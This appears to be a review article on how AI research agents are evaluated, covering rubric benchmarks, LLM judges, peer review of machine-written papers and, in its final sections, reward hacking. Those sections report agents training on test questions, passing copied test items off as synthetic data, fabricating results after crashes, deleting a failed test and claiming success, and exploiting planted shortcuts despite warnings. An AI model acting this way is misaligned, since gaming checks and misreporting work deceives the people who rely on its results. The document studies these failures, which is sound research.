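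The agents had generous resources. They worked without a time limit and could search the web, and on six of the problems they had eight H200 chips. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. Together the nine agents ran for more than 1,900 hours and produced 135 submissions, none of them valid. This table shows how many of its 15 papers each agent got past each condition:

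| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict grading, only one submission, from GPT-6-Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient. The 114 integrity failures most often involved a paper that didn't match its own code, a problem the judge found in 90 submissions.

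No agent produced a valid paper, but that result combines serious faults with minor ones. In 128 submissions, the judge found required files or records missing or inadequate, such as a timestamped plan written before the tests. It found missed scientific targets in 83 submissions and recorded no such miss in the other 52. The plan and logs matter because nobody can check the findings without them. But the 90% columns, or the share of individual requirements each agent met, better show how close agents are to doing the science. GPT-6-Astra met 84% of the requirements in the direction-specific rubrics and GLM-5.3 met 44%, although both get a zero on sufficiency under strict grading.

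### Hidden papers, costs and withdrawn guidance

Scientists with unpublished ideas to spare are hard to find. *ResearchClawBench* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) builds its 40 tasks, which span 10 fields, from published papers that it hides from the agent. The agent gets the research question, the raw data and some related literature, and has to reach the findings on its own.

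In one task, the agent gets measurements of two black holes and must work out what they imply about a hypothetical family of very light particles. Experts built the rubric from a published paper that the agent can't see. Reading the black holes' masses and spins correctly has a weight of 0.20, and working out which particle masses the data rule out has a weight of 0.30. A total score of 50 means that the agent's evidence is as strong as the paper's, and a higher score means that it is stronger. An agent can therefore earn credit for improving on the paper, which it can't do in a replication test.

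So far, agents haven't reached the top of the scale. The best of seven agents, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Taking the best agent's score on each task raises the average only to 24.6, so the agents mostly struggle with the same tasks. One of their most common failings is a "protocol mismatch", where the agent's experiments didn't follow the expected design. Some of these mismatches may have been real mistakes, and others may have been reasonable designs that the original paper didn't use. It is hard to tell the two apart with a rubric built from a single paper.

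AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2, is much broader, with over 2,400 problems in four categories: literature search and understanding, coding, data analysis, and whole projects from idea to report. It supplies its own literature-search tools so that differences in access to papers don't decide the ranking. It also reports what each agent costs to run. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), published in April, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 58.0% at $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61, less than half the cost. Opus 4.7 scored 2.7 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but cost 62% more per problem. A laboratory with thousands of routine analyses to run might sensibly pick the cheaper agent.

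The institute's results also show that partial credit is a poor guide to whether whole projects are completed correctly. On its hardest set of such projects, the best agent of August 2025 often completed 60–70% of the required steps, but it finished only 3% of the projects without a fault.

A rubric score also depends on how much the task description gives away. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *ASI-Bench*. Over 40 experts spent more than 31,000 hours building 60 research projects in 11 fields, or about 500 hours per project. Each project comes in several versions with the same data and scoring. In one project, on predicting how a physical system evolves, the fullest version gives the agent the governing equation and the procedure for solving it. The next version gives only the class of equation and some suitable techniques, and the one after that gives only the data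 and the goal.

Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, agents scored 50.9 on average when given the full procedure, 29.1 when told which method to use, and 26.6 when they had to choose a method themselves. Adding irrelevant information to the version without a named method made almost no difference. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from removing the step-by-step instructions, and having to choose the method lowered the average by only about 2.5 points more. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored slightly higher without the method's name (51.6) than with it (49.6), but the difference is within the margin of error.

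Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure. The data fit that conclusion, but they don't show that agents choose methods well. An agent that can't carry out the right method does little better when told which one to use, even if it would have chosen badly on its own.

ASI-Bench is only partly a rubric benchmark. According to *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which adapts its tasks, each project has its own scoring program with private reference results, and only some of these programs use an LLM judge. But the finding matters for anyone who writes a rubric and shows it to the agent. If the requirements spell out the procedure, the scores will measure how well the agent follows instructions more than how well it plans a study.

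### How far to trust the judge

Rubric scores can be no more reliable than the language model that applies the rubric. Garikaparthi and colleagues distrust LLM judges of research ideas, but applying a rubric is easier than judging an idea. The model checks facts, such as whether a log contains twenty runs per setting, rather than forecasting whether an idea is promising.

Lee and colleagues tested their judge against the scientists who had set the problems. Each scientist received three agent-written follow-ups to their own paper, without knowing which agent had written which. They said whether each one met its goal, what weaknesses they would raise as a reviewer, and how it compared with their original paper in quality and impact. The team split the answers into 247 separate criticisms. It then checked whether the rubrics covered each criticism and, if so, whether the judge had reached the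 same verdict. Converted from percentages into counts, the results were:

| Question | Criticisms | Covered by a rubric | Covered, and judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| What would a reviewer object to? | 133 | 125 | 104 (78%) |
| Is it as good as the original? | 73 | 55 | 35 (48%) |

The perfect score on the first question is encouraging because the scientists settled the rubrics before they saw any of the papers. But the comparison starts from faults that experts found, so it mainly measures whether the judge detects them too. A judge that failed everything would also do well. How often this judge fails work that an expert would accept is a separate question, and it matters because every submission to the benchmark failed.

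A judge should also give the same grade when it reassesses the same submission. Lee and colleagues had two models grade 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times on 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 57.7%. But Claude was more consistent on individual requirements. It repeated its rating on 95% of direction-specific requirements, compared with 90% for GPT-6-Astra. Under strict grading, one changed rating can change the overall grade, and Claude's changes were more often on the requirements that decided it. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6-Astra as their judge. They run it four times and count a requirement as met only if at least three runs agree.

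The repeat test also suggests that the headline result depends a little on the choice of judge. Claude's four runs disagreed on whether one of the 52 submissions met all three conditions, so at least one run passed it. GPT-6-Astra never passed any of the 52 on even the first two conditions together. A single stray pass doesn't amount to a valid paper, but the "none of 135" result reflects how one judge read the submissions as well as how the agents performed.

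The choice of GPT-6-Astra as judge is a further worry because it is also the top-scoring agent. Models may favour text that resembles their own, and the comparison with the scientists can't rule that out, since none of the papers they read came from GPT-6-Astra. Similarly, Ai2 points out that a Claude model grades the whole projects in AstaBench and that Claude Opus 4.7 leads that category. But favouritism isn't inevitable. In Qwen's Code-Dev comparison, the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and it put both Qwen's and OpenAI's models ahead of Anthropic's. The obvious remedy is to have judges from several developers grade the same submissions and to publish all their scores.

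Judges also change over time. Ai2 had to replace the models that graded two parts of AstaBench with newer ones after their providers withdrew them. The new judge for whole projects was stricter and caught fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably, so Ai2 rescored the older entries. The original PaperBench results used o3-mini as judge, while Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, so part of any difference between their scores may come from the grading. A scoring script from 2024 will still give the same answer today. An open-weight judge would come closer to that consistency because no company could withdraw it.

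Ordinary programs can do some of the judge's work. *PAPERBENCHX* uses fixed checks for units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and uses the model only for requirements that need interpretation. It also ignores claims in the agent's report unless a clean rerun produces the evidence. Before accepting a task, the task's makers score successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to see whether the rubric separates them. Building and validating a task takes about ten hours of expert time, far less than the weeks that each PaperBench rubric tree took.

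None of these measures helps much with the last row of the table, quality and impact, where the rubrics and the judge together reproduced fewer than half of the experts' criticisms. One scientist complained that a paper described earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this point, and the judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several others. The judge missed that these comparisons gave no reason for the method's design. Lee and colleagues accept this limit. They use rubrics to check the conditions that a good paper must meet, and leave experts to judge whether it is good science.

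## The case for judgement by human experts

Experts already shape scores and rubrics by choosing the measure or writing the requirements. The case for having them also judge the research itself is that nobody can list in advance everything that makes research good or bad. A study succeeds when people who know the field accept it as an answer to its question, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it may only occur to them as they read. Suppose an agent tries six ways of detecting a fault, reports honestly that all six failed, and concludes that detection is impossible. Its report could satisfy a long list of requirements about experiments, logs and honesty, but a specialist would still see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

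Many forecasts of faster AI progress assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and then decide whether the results are useful. Asking experts to judge finished work also tests that arrangement directly.

But experts disagree with one another, and they can miss flaws when they hurry. How much weight their verdicts deserve depends heavily on who they are and how long they spend on a paper.

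### Machine-written papers in blind review

Conferences already run a large system of expert judgement. In blind peer review, volunteers read and score a paper without knowing who wrote it. Blind review appeals to developers of research agents because a machine-written paper has to meet the same standard as a human-written one.

The best-known trial used the system described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). Given a broad topic, the software proposes a hypothesis, explores a tree of possible experiments and writes up the results. Unlike its predecessor, it doesn't need code templates written by people. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 ICLR workshop, and one passed the acceptance threshold with an average reviewer score of 6.33, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. That score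 placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew the paper, as planned, because researchers had not yet agreed whether AI-generated work belongs in the same venues as human work.

The system did the research, but The Decoder reports that people supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. Sakana AI itself judged none of the three submitted papers good enough for the main ICLR conference.

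In March 2026 Nature published the human team's account of the project (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). This was not a second acceptance for the system, whose own paper got no further than the workshop. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the bar there is "substantially lower" than at the main conference. Scientific American's report on the study relayed the view that the workshop paper was mediocre.

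Intology announced in May 2025 that the main ACL conference had accepted Zochi's paper, which presents an automated way of getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. The conference was more selective than the ICLR workshops, accepting about one in five submissions (1,700 of more than 8,300; ACL, 2025) compared with their 60–70%. Intology described Zochi as having passed peer review independently, but Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in the rebuttal, in which authors answer reviewers' objections. A good rebuttal can get a borderline paper accepted, so the acceptance is evidence about Zochi and its human helpers together.

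Reviewers' consent also caused a dispute. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Sakana AI had informed ICLR's leaders and obtained the reviewers' consent, while Intology, which had also submitted Zochi's work to ICLR workshops, had not. Some academics complained that companies were using reviewers' unpaid labour to test and advertise their products. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, avoids the problem because everyone there knows that AI wrote the papers.

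### Why an acceptance is weak evidence

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

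| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, and each rejected roughly half of what the other accepted. They agreed on 74% of papers, compared with about 64% if both had chosen at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate.

To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence divided each review score into three parts:

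score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + that reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After removing differences in reviewers' leniency, the estimated variance in scores was 1.28 for quality, meaning what all reviewers of a paper see in common, and 1.27 for personal opinion. So about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that another reviewer would not have shared.

The conference grew much larger over the next few years, and the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found about the same inconsistency as in the first experiment. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and a second round of reviewing would have changed about half of the accepted list.

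Rejections seem to be more informative than acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference and found no significant correlation between these counts and review scores among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to collect more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best ones. This limits what people can learn about research agents from peer review, because companies announce acceptances, which seem to be the less informative result.

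An acceptance also means little unless the developer says how many papers it submitted. If each paper has probability p of acceptance and a developer submits n of them, then:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer could announce the success without mentioning the 18 or 19 rejections. The calculation assumes that the papers' outcomes are independent, which may not be true of papers written by agents. If all 20 shared the same flaw and were either all accepted or all rejected, the chance would still be only 10%. The real figure is probably between the two, and agents can write papers so cheaply that a developer could submit many more than 20.

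Sakana AI avoided the worst of this by disclosing all three of its submissions. But one acceptance out of three is unremarkable at a workshop that accepts around 65% of papers. Three ordinary submissions would have about a 96% chance of at least one acceptance, and would average about two.

Better disclosure would fix the counting problem, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time or knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, who are often inexperienced or work on other topics. NeurIPS doesn't ask them to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours may never find out whether a machine's result is correct, let alone new.

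Blind review also makes it hard to tell what went wrong with a bad paper. Lee and colleagues observe that when an agent chose its own question, the fault may lie in the idea, the execution, or both.

### How a shadow evaluation works

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the question in advance. Because the question comes from an unpublished paper, the agent can't look up the findings. The paper's authors grade the result, and unlike the scientists in *Into the Unknown*, they can decide what they require after seeing the work.

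The study used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, so the task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the change in the data is harmless.

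The original authors wrote a research question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set a budget large enough for the agent to answer it. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 of model use, GPUs, web access and the ability to hand work to sub-agents. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewing tools, including a sub-agent that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

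The team stepped in three times. It fixed a scaffold bug that was crashing sessions. It extended the five-day deadline by a day because the agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". It also asked the agents to rewrite both papers to make them more readable. The extension and the rewrite could only have helped the agents, so they don't explain the poor results.

### What the authors thought

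The authors graded the papers on the scales that conference reviewers use:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN review shows what a specialist can add. The agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none made a useful alarm, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". He knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't help, so he could confirm the individual results while rejecting the general claim. As a fallback, the agent proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as a version of methods from two earlier papers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing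 and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected to how the agent chose and measured personality traits. It picked five, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It then trained models on text typical of each trait and measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. A model could score well by picking up vocabulary, without any deeper change in personality.

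Both reviewers praised the agents' literature reviews and found their opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa was interested in the unexpected result that a model trained only on the style of a misbehaving AI did not start misbehaving more widely. Nguyen commended the honest account of limitations in the paper he reviewed. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor research judgement, such as abandoning promising ideas after weak tests and never starting afresh.

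Before learning the results, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

The agents' own AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms as the authors, including that the Personas traits were hand-picked, which raises the question of whether human experts were necessary. But it buried the serious faults among minor ones and mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the study can't establish whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

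### The repeat with a second model

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, keeping the same time limit and $3,000 budget. Whenever the agent stopped early with budget left, the software had another copy of the model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work.

Opus 4.8 had finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. The new agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its entire budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. It did find and use a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the earlier run had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and its paper again contributed nothing new.

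This makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. But the evidence is weaker than for the main runs, because the published author reviews cover only the two Opus 4.8 papers. The conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol are based on the team's own analysis and on AI reviews.

The repeat also doesn't show how much a better scaffold could help, because the team spent less effort tuning the Codex setup than OpenClaw. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of Nature's *AI isn’t ready to research itself* (2026), an outside expert thought the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of its problems. Most of the twelve collaborators also thought a stronger scaffold might make a difference.

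### How much two rejections can prove

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents succeeded 78% of the time, two attempts would both fail about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the accept-or-reject verdicts alone can't rule out even that rate. The scores are much stronger evidence against it, since 2/6 and 1/6 are far from acceptance and the papers' faults were basic. But we can't tell from two questions in one branch of science how agents would do in another, or on more routine research.

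The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. A reviewer who had not worked on the question would not have made that comparison. Still, most of Africa's objections, such as the circular word count, don't depend on preferring his own approach, and the AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised several of them too.

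The people involved also have close ties. Africa and Nguyen are co-authors of the evaluation, and one member of its core team is a co-author of the TabPFN paper. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the team's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They want people who disagree to join the core team of future studies. Publishing the reviews helps, but outsiders can fully check only the Personas run.

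Even an unbiased author is only one judge, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that co-authors disagree on the merit of papers about a third of the time. Having two authors grade each submission separately would show how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

The number of papers a study needs depends on its claim. To show that agents succeed less than 10% of the time, a study would need about 30 attempts on different questions, all of them failures. Comparing agents with people takes more papers, because human researchers have to work on the same questions. If people succeeded half the time and agents 10% of the time, about 20 papers from each side would probably reveal the difference. If people succeeded only a quarter of the time, close to the normal NeurIPS acceptance rate, and agents still 10%, it would take about 100 from each. The authors should grade all the papers without knowing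 which came from agents, although an agent's writing style might identify it.

At $3,000 per attempt, 100 agent papers could cost up to $300,000 in model use, excluding chips and human researchers. Grading is probably the harder problem. The authors need days to grade each paper, and the team spent more than a hundred hours reading logs for this small study. A study of 20 to 30 questions seems feasible for a well-funded group and would be a large improvement.

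Willing authors may be easier to find than expected, at least for smaller requests. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited preprint authors to judge AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 people took part, providing 25,139 sets of ratings on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Rating a hypothesis takes far less work than reviewing a full paper, and the people who accept may not be typical. But the response suggests that a large study could ask authors to screen many agents' ideas and then review a smaller number of finished papers.

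### Evidence from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no findings appear to have been published by early December 2026. Models have improved since the original runs, so the 2/6 and 1/6 results describe agents from the middle of the year. The closest later test on open questions from working scientists is *Into the Unknown*, where none of the 135 submissions met every condition.

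The evidence on newer models is mixed. Two studies from November 2026 include them, though neither is a shadow evaluation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee's work. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention a broader analysis in which AI exceeded an expert baseline at directing its own research.

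Rerunning the original questions on these models wouldn't be a clean test of progress, because the Personas paper is now public. A new agent could find it online, and future models may train on it. Each question works as a shadow evaluation only while its paper is private. To compare this year's agents with next year's, researchers will need different papers, and enough of them that one unusually easy or difficult question doesn't decide the result.

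## Whether a high score can be trusted

Scoring scripts, rubrics and expert reviewers mostly assess what an agent submits, which may not reflect the work it did. Researchers disagree about how far a good score or a finished paper shows that the research took place. Supporters of program-scored tasks can point out that an agent gains nothing by making up predictions, because the script would mark them wrong, though an agent can also get predictions right for the wrong reasons. Papers are even less protected against made-up results, because the agent fills in the tables itself.

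### Cheating, invention and honest mistakes

People often use "cheating" for three problems that need different remedies: reward hacking, invented results and honest error.

In a clear case of reward hacking on PostTrainBench, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and trained its model on ten copies of them. It wrote in a code comment that the aim was to "overfit to GPQA". A model trained this way can score well without any gain in scientific knowledge.

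An agent can invent or misreport results, so that the numbers in its paper don't come from the experiment it describes. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that failed to get its experiment running, generated simulated results and wrote them up. A human reviewer became suspicious because the figures for how well the model fitted the data were unrealistic.

Honest error is harder to identify because it depends on what the agent understood. BFCL, the function-calling test in PostTrainBench, is available online with its test questions in a subset labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on that subset, and Rank and colleagues write that it "failed to recognize" what the subset contained. They still classify this as reward hacking, since their definition covers any gain that doesn't come from a better model. The score is worthless whether the agent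 cheated knowingly or by mistake. A correct label might have prevented this mistake, but would not have stopped MiniMax M2.5.

About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. It generated data with them anyway around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's context by then.

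### How often agents invent results

MLR-Bench has 201 tasks, each based on the topic of a workshop at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. A topic such as "uncertainty and hallucination in foundation models" only sets a theme, so the agent has to come up with an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write the paper. Chen and colleagues tested models' ideas and proposals on all 201 topics. Because experiments take much longer, they ran them on ten hand-picked topics, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Claude Code scaffold.

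On eight of the ten tasks, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. The paper's statement that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases comes from this count. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%. The figure also describes one agent from early 2025.

The logs show that a program crashed or software was missing, and the agent filled the gap with generated numbers instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when it had been instructed not to fabricate anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to favour output that looks complete.

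The finished papers gave little sign of the problem. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did the writing, the LLM judges gave its papers 7.75 out of 10 for clarity and 4.05 for soundness. The judges had access to the code and logs, and they found more invented results than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers. But the count of eight depends on the LLM judges being right. Chen and colleagues found that the judges' scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other, but agreement on scores doesn't confirm each finding of fabrication.

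Newer models still misreport their work, though no comparable rate is available for them. In *Into the Unknown*, most papers by 2026 agents failed the integrity check, although most of GPT-6-Astra's passed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. In one of these, the agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

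The 80% and the 2% are not comparable enough to show a trend. Zhang counted only severe cases, in ordinary programming work, while the MLR-Bench agent had to produce a whole study and couldn't ask anyone for help. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the strongest models now report their research honestly more often than weaker ones, but not reliably.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

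In most benchmarks, researchers discover a shortcut only after an agent has used it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains shortcuts that the researchers planted, so they knew what to look for. Its three tasks use artificial data tables. The agent repeatedly edits a prediction program and sees its score on a public test set. The researchers then score the final program on held-out data where the shortcut no longer works.

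One task has several rows from each "entity", which could be a person or a device. The value to predict has three parts:

target = part predictable from the features + entity offset + noise

Suppose the entities are patients and the target is blood pressure. The offset is how far a patient's pressure runs above or below what the features predict. The same patients appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each patient's earlier readings and average them. The held-out data contain only new patients, who have no earlier readings.

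Suppose, for illustration, that the offsets have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has one of 2. A program that doesn't look up patients can't predict the offset, so its typical error is at best √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, on both sets. A program that does look them up has an error of little more than 2 on the public test and at least 10.2 on the held-out data. The gap of about 8 reveals the lookup.

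In another task, each row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. An agent can find the copies and reuse their targets, but this doesn't work on the held-out rows.

In the remaining task, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, and a good researcher would report that. An agent could easily go wrong here without cheating. The smallest version has only 20 public test rows. If an agent tried 50 unrelated models, each no better than guessing, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one scored 70% or more. Reporting the best one as a discovery would then be a false conclusion, even though the agent had reported its score accurately.

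Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and had two LLM judges classify each run. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. On the two tasks with a numerical target, the median gap between public and held-out error was 1.005 for runs classified as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. Most of the other runs also did slightly worse on held-out data, so the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one. The judges saw the held-out scores before deciding, so the gap isn't independent proof that they were right.

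In half of the runs, the prompt also warned agents against leakage, duplicates, entity overlap and other shortcuts. This made surprisingly little difference:

| Agent | Hacked, no warning | Hacked, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
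| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| **Average** | **60.2%** | **54.0%** |

The average fell by only 6.2 points, and without GPT-5.4 it would have fallen by about 3. Kimi K2.5 looks like the most honest agent, but more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The 60.2% may overstate how often agents cheated. Agents without the warning were told to get the best score and not to use the public test's answers. Looking up an entity's earlier values breaks neither instruction, and many people in a data-science contest would do it. The judges also counted programs that ended up exploiting a shortcut through "ordinary optimization", which includes some honest errors. The 54.0% is more troubling because those agents had a warning that covered the planted shortcuts.

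For six of the seven agents, another LLM judge found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as hacked. In about a third of its hacked runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned whether its method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't reduce hacking. The hacking rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

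More specific rules may work better, because "don't train on the test questions" is much easier to follow than a general instruction to do valid science. In a preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from the PostTrainBench prompt, including the one against training on test data. The agent cheated in four of five runs without the rules and in none of four runs with them. The sample is tiny, and the runs differed in length.

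All seven agents run on models from the first part of 2026 or earlier, and every BaitBench task includes a shortcut as bait. The results show what those agents tended to do when a shortcut was available. They don't measure how often real research offers one.

### What the PostTrainBench audit found

PostTrainBench shows what happens when nobody plants the shortcuts. In early versions, one agent altered the scoring software and another submitted a ready-made model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added an LLM judge. When they extended the benchmark to more agents, the judge went through each run's code, training scripts and data, and it raised 23 flags for contamination, spread across five agents. The violations were of four kinds:

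- **Training on the test itself.** This was the most common, and MiniMax M2.5's use of GPQA is an example.
- **Copying test questions into "synthetic" data.** Some agents wrote the questions into their own scripts and presented them as newly made examples.
- **Working backwards from the test.** Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at them. Kimi K2.5 took themes and grading criteria from the files of HealthBench, the medical test.
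- **Using data derived from the test.** Claude Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that contains problems adapted from HumanEval, the coding test.

An agent could do the last of these without realising it, but copying questions and calling them synthetic is hard to explain as an accident. Separately, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official assistant version of a model after its own training attempts had failed, with that reason stated openly in its code.

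Each flagged run gets the untrained model's score, which can affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of them were among its 12 runs on HumanEval, which makes up about 10.6% of the overall score. If one HumanEval run that would have scored 50% drops to the raw models' average of 12.8%, the agent's overall score falls by about a third of a point. Eight such runs would lower it by 2.6 points, more than the 1.6 points between first and second place in March. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first in the published ranking, which applies the penalties. That ranking alone doesn't show how far the audit moved the other agents. In the version of the paper presented at ICML, the best agent scores 27.9%, up from 23.2% in March, though newer agents or other changes could explain the rise.

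Rank and colleagues note that the highest-scoring agent also cheated most often, and they suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their data are mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and was never flagged. More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *CoEvoBench* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents improve a small model and the software around it, confirmed violations in 22 of 75 runs. Kimi, Qwen and GLM models accounted for 20 of them, Claude Opus for two and OpenAI's Astra for none.

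Cheating can distort the choice between runs even if strong agents are no more likely to cheat than weak ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) covers 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction models. Ten runs broke the rules on data or prediction, and they were among the highest-scoring. Someone who picked the best run by score alone would therefore have been especially likely to pick one that broke the rules.

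### What held-out tests catch

Once the data exist, held-out scoring is the easiest defence to apply. It exposes an agent that has fitted its work to a public test, as in BaitBench, and each extra run takes little more than computing time. Most of the work is in making the hidden set, which has to differ from the public one in a way that makes the agent's shortcut fail. If BaitBench's held-out rows had come from the same entities as its training rows, the lookup would have worked on them too, and the gap between the public and held-out scores would have vanished.

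A held-out test can't detect every broken rule. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, five of the ten runs that broke the rules had added a labelled evaluation file to their training data. None of them read the hidden test, so their higher scores may reflect real improvement from data they weren't allowed to use. The hidden test measured their accuracy correctly, but the comparison with other agents was unfair. Held-out scoring also fails when the answers are available elsewhere, and it doesn't protect against made-up figures in a paper that no program checks.

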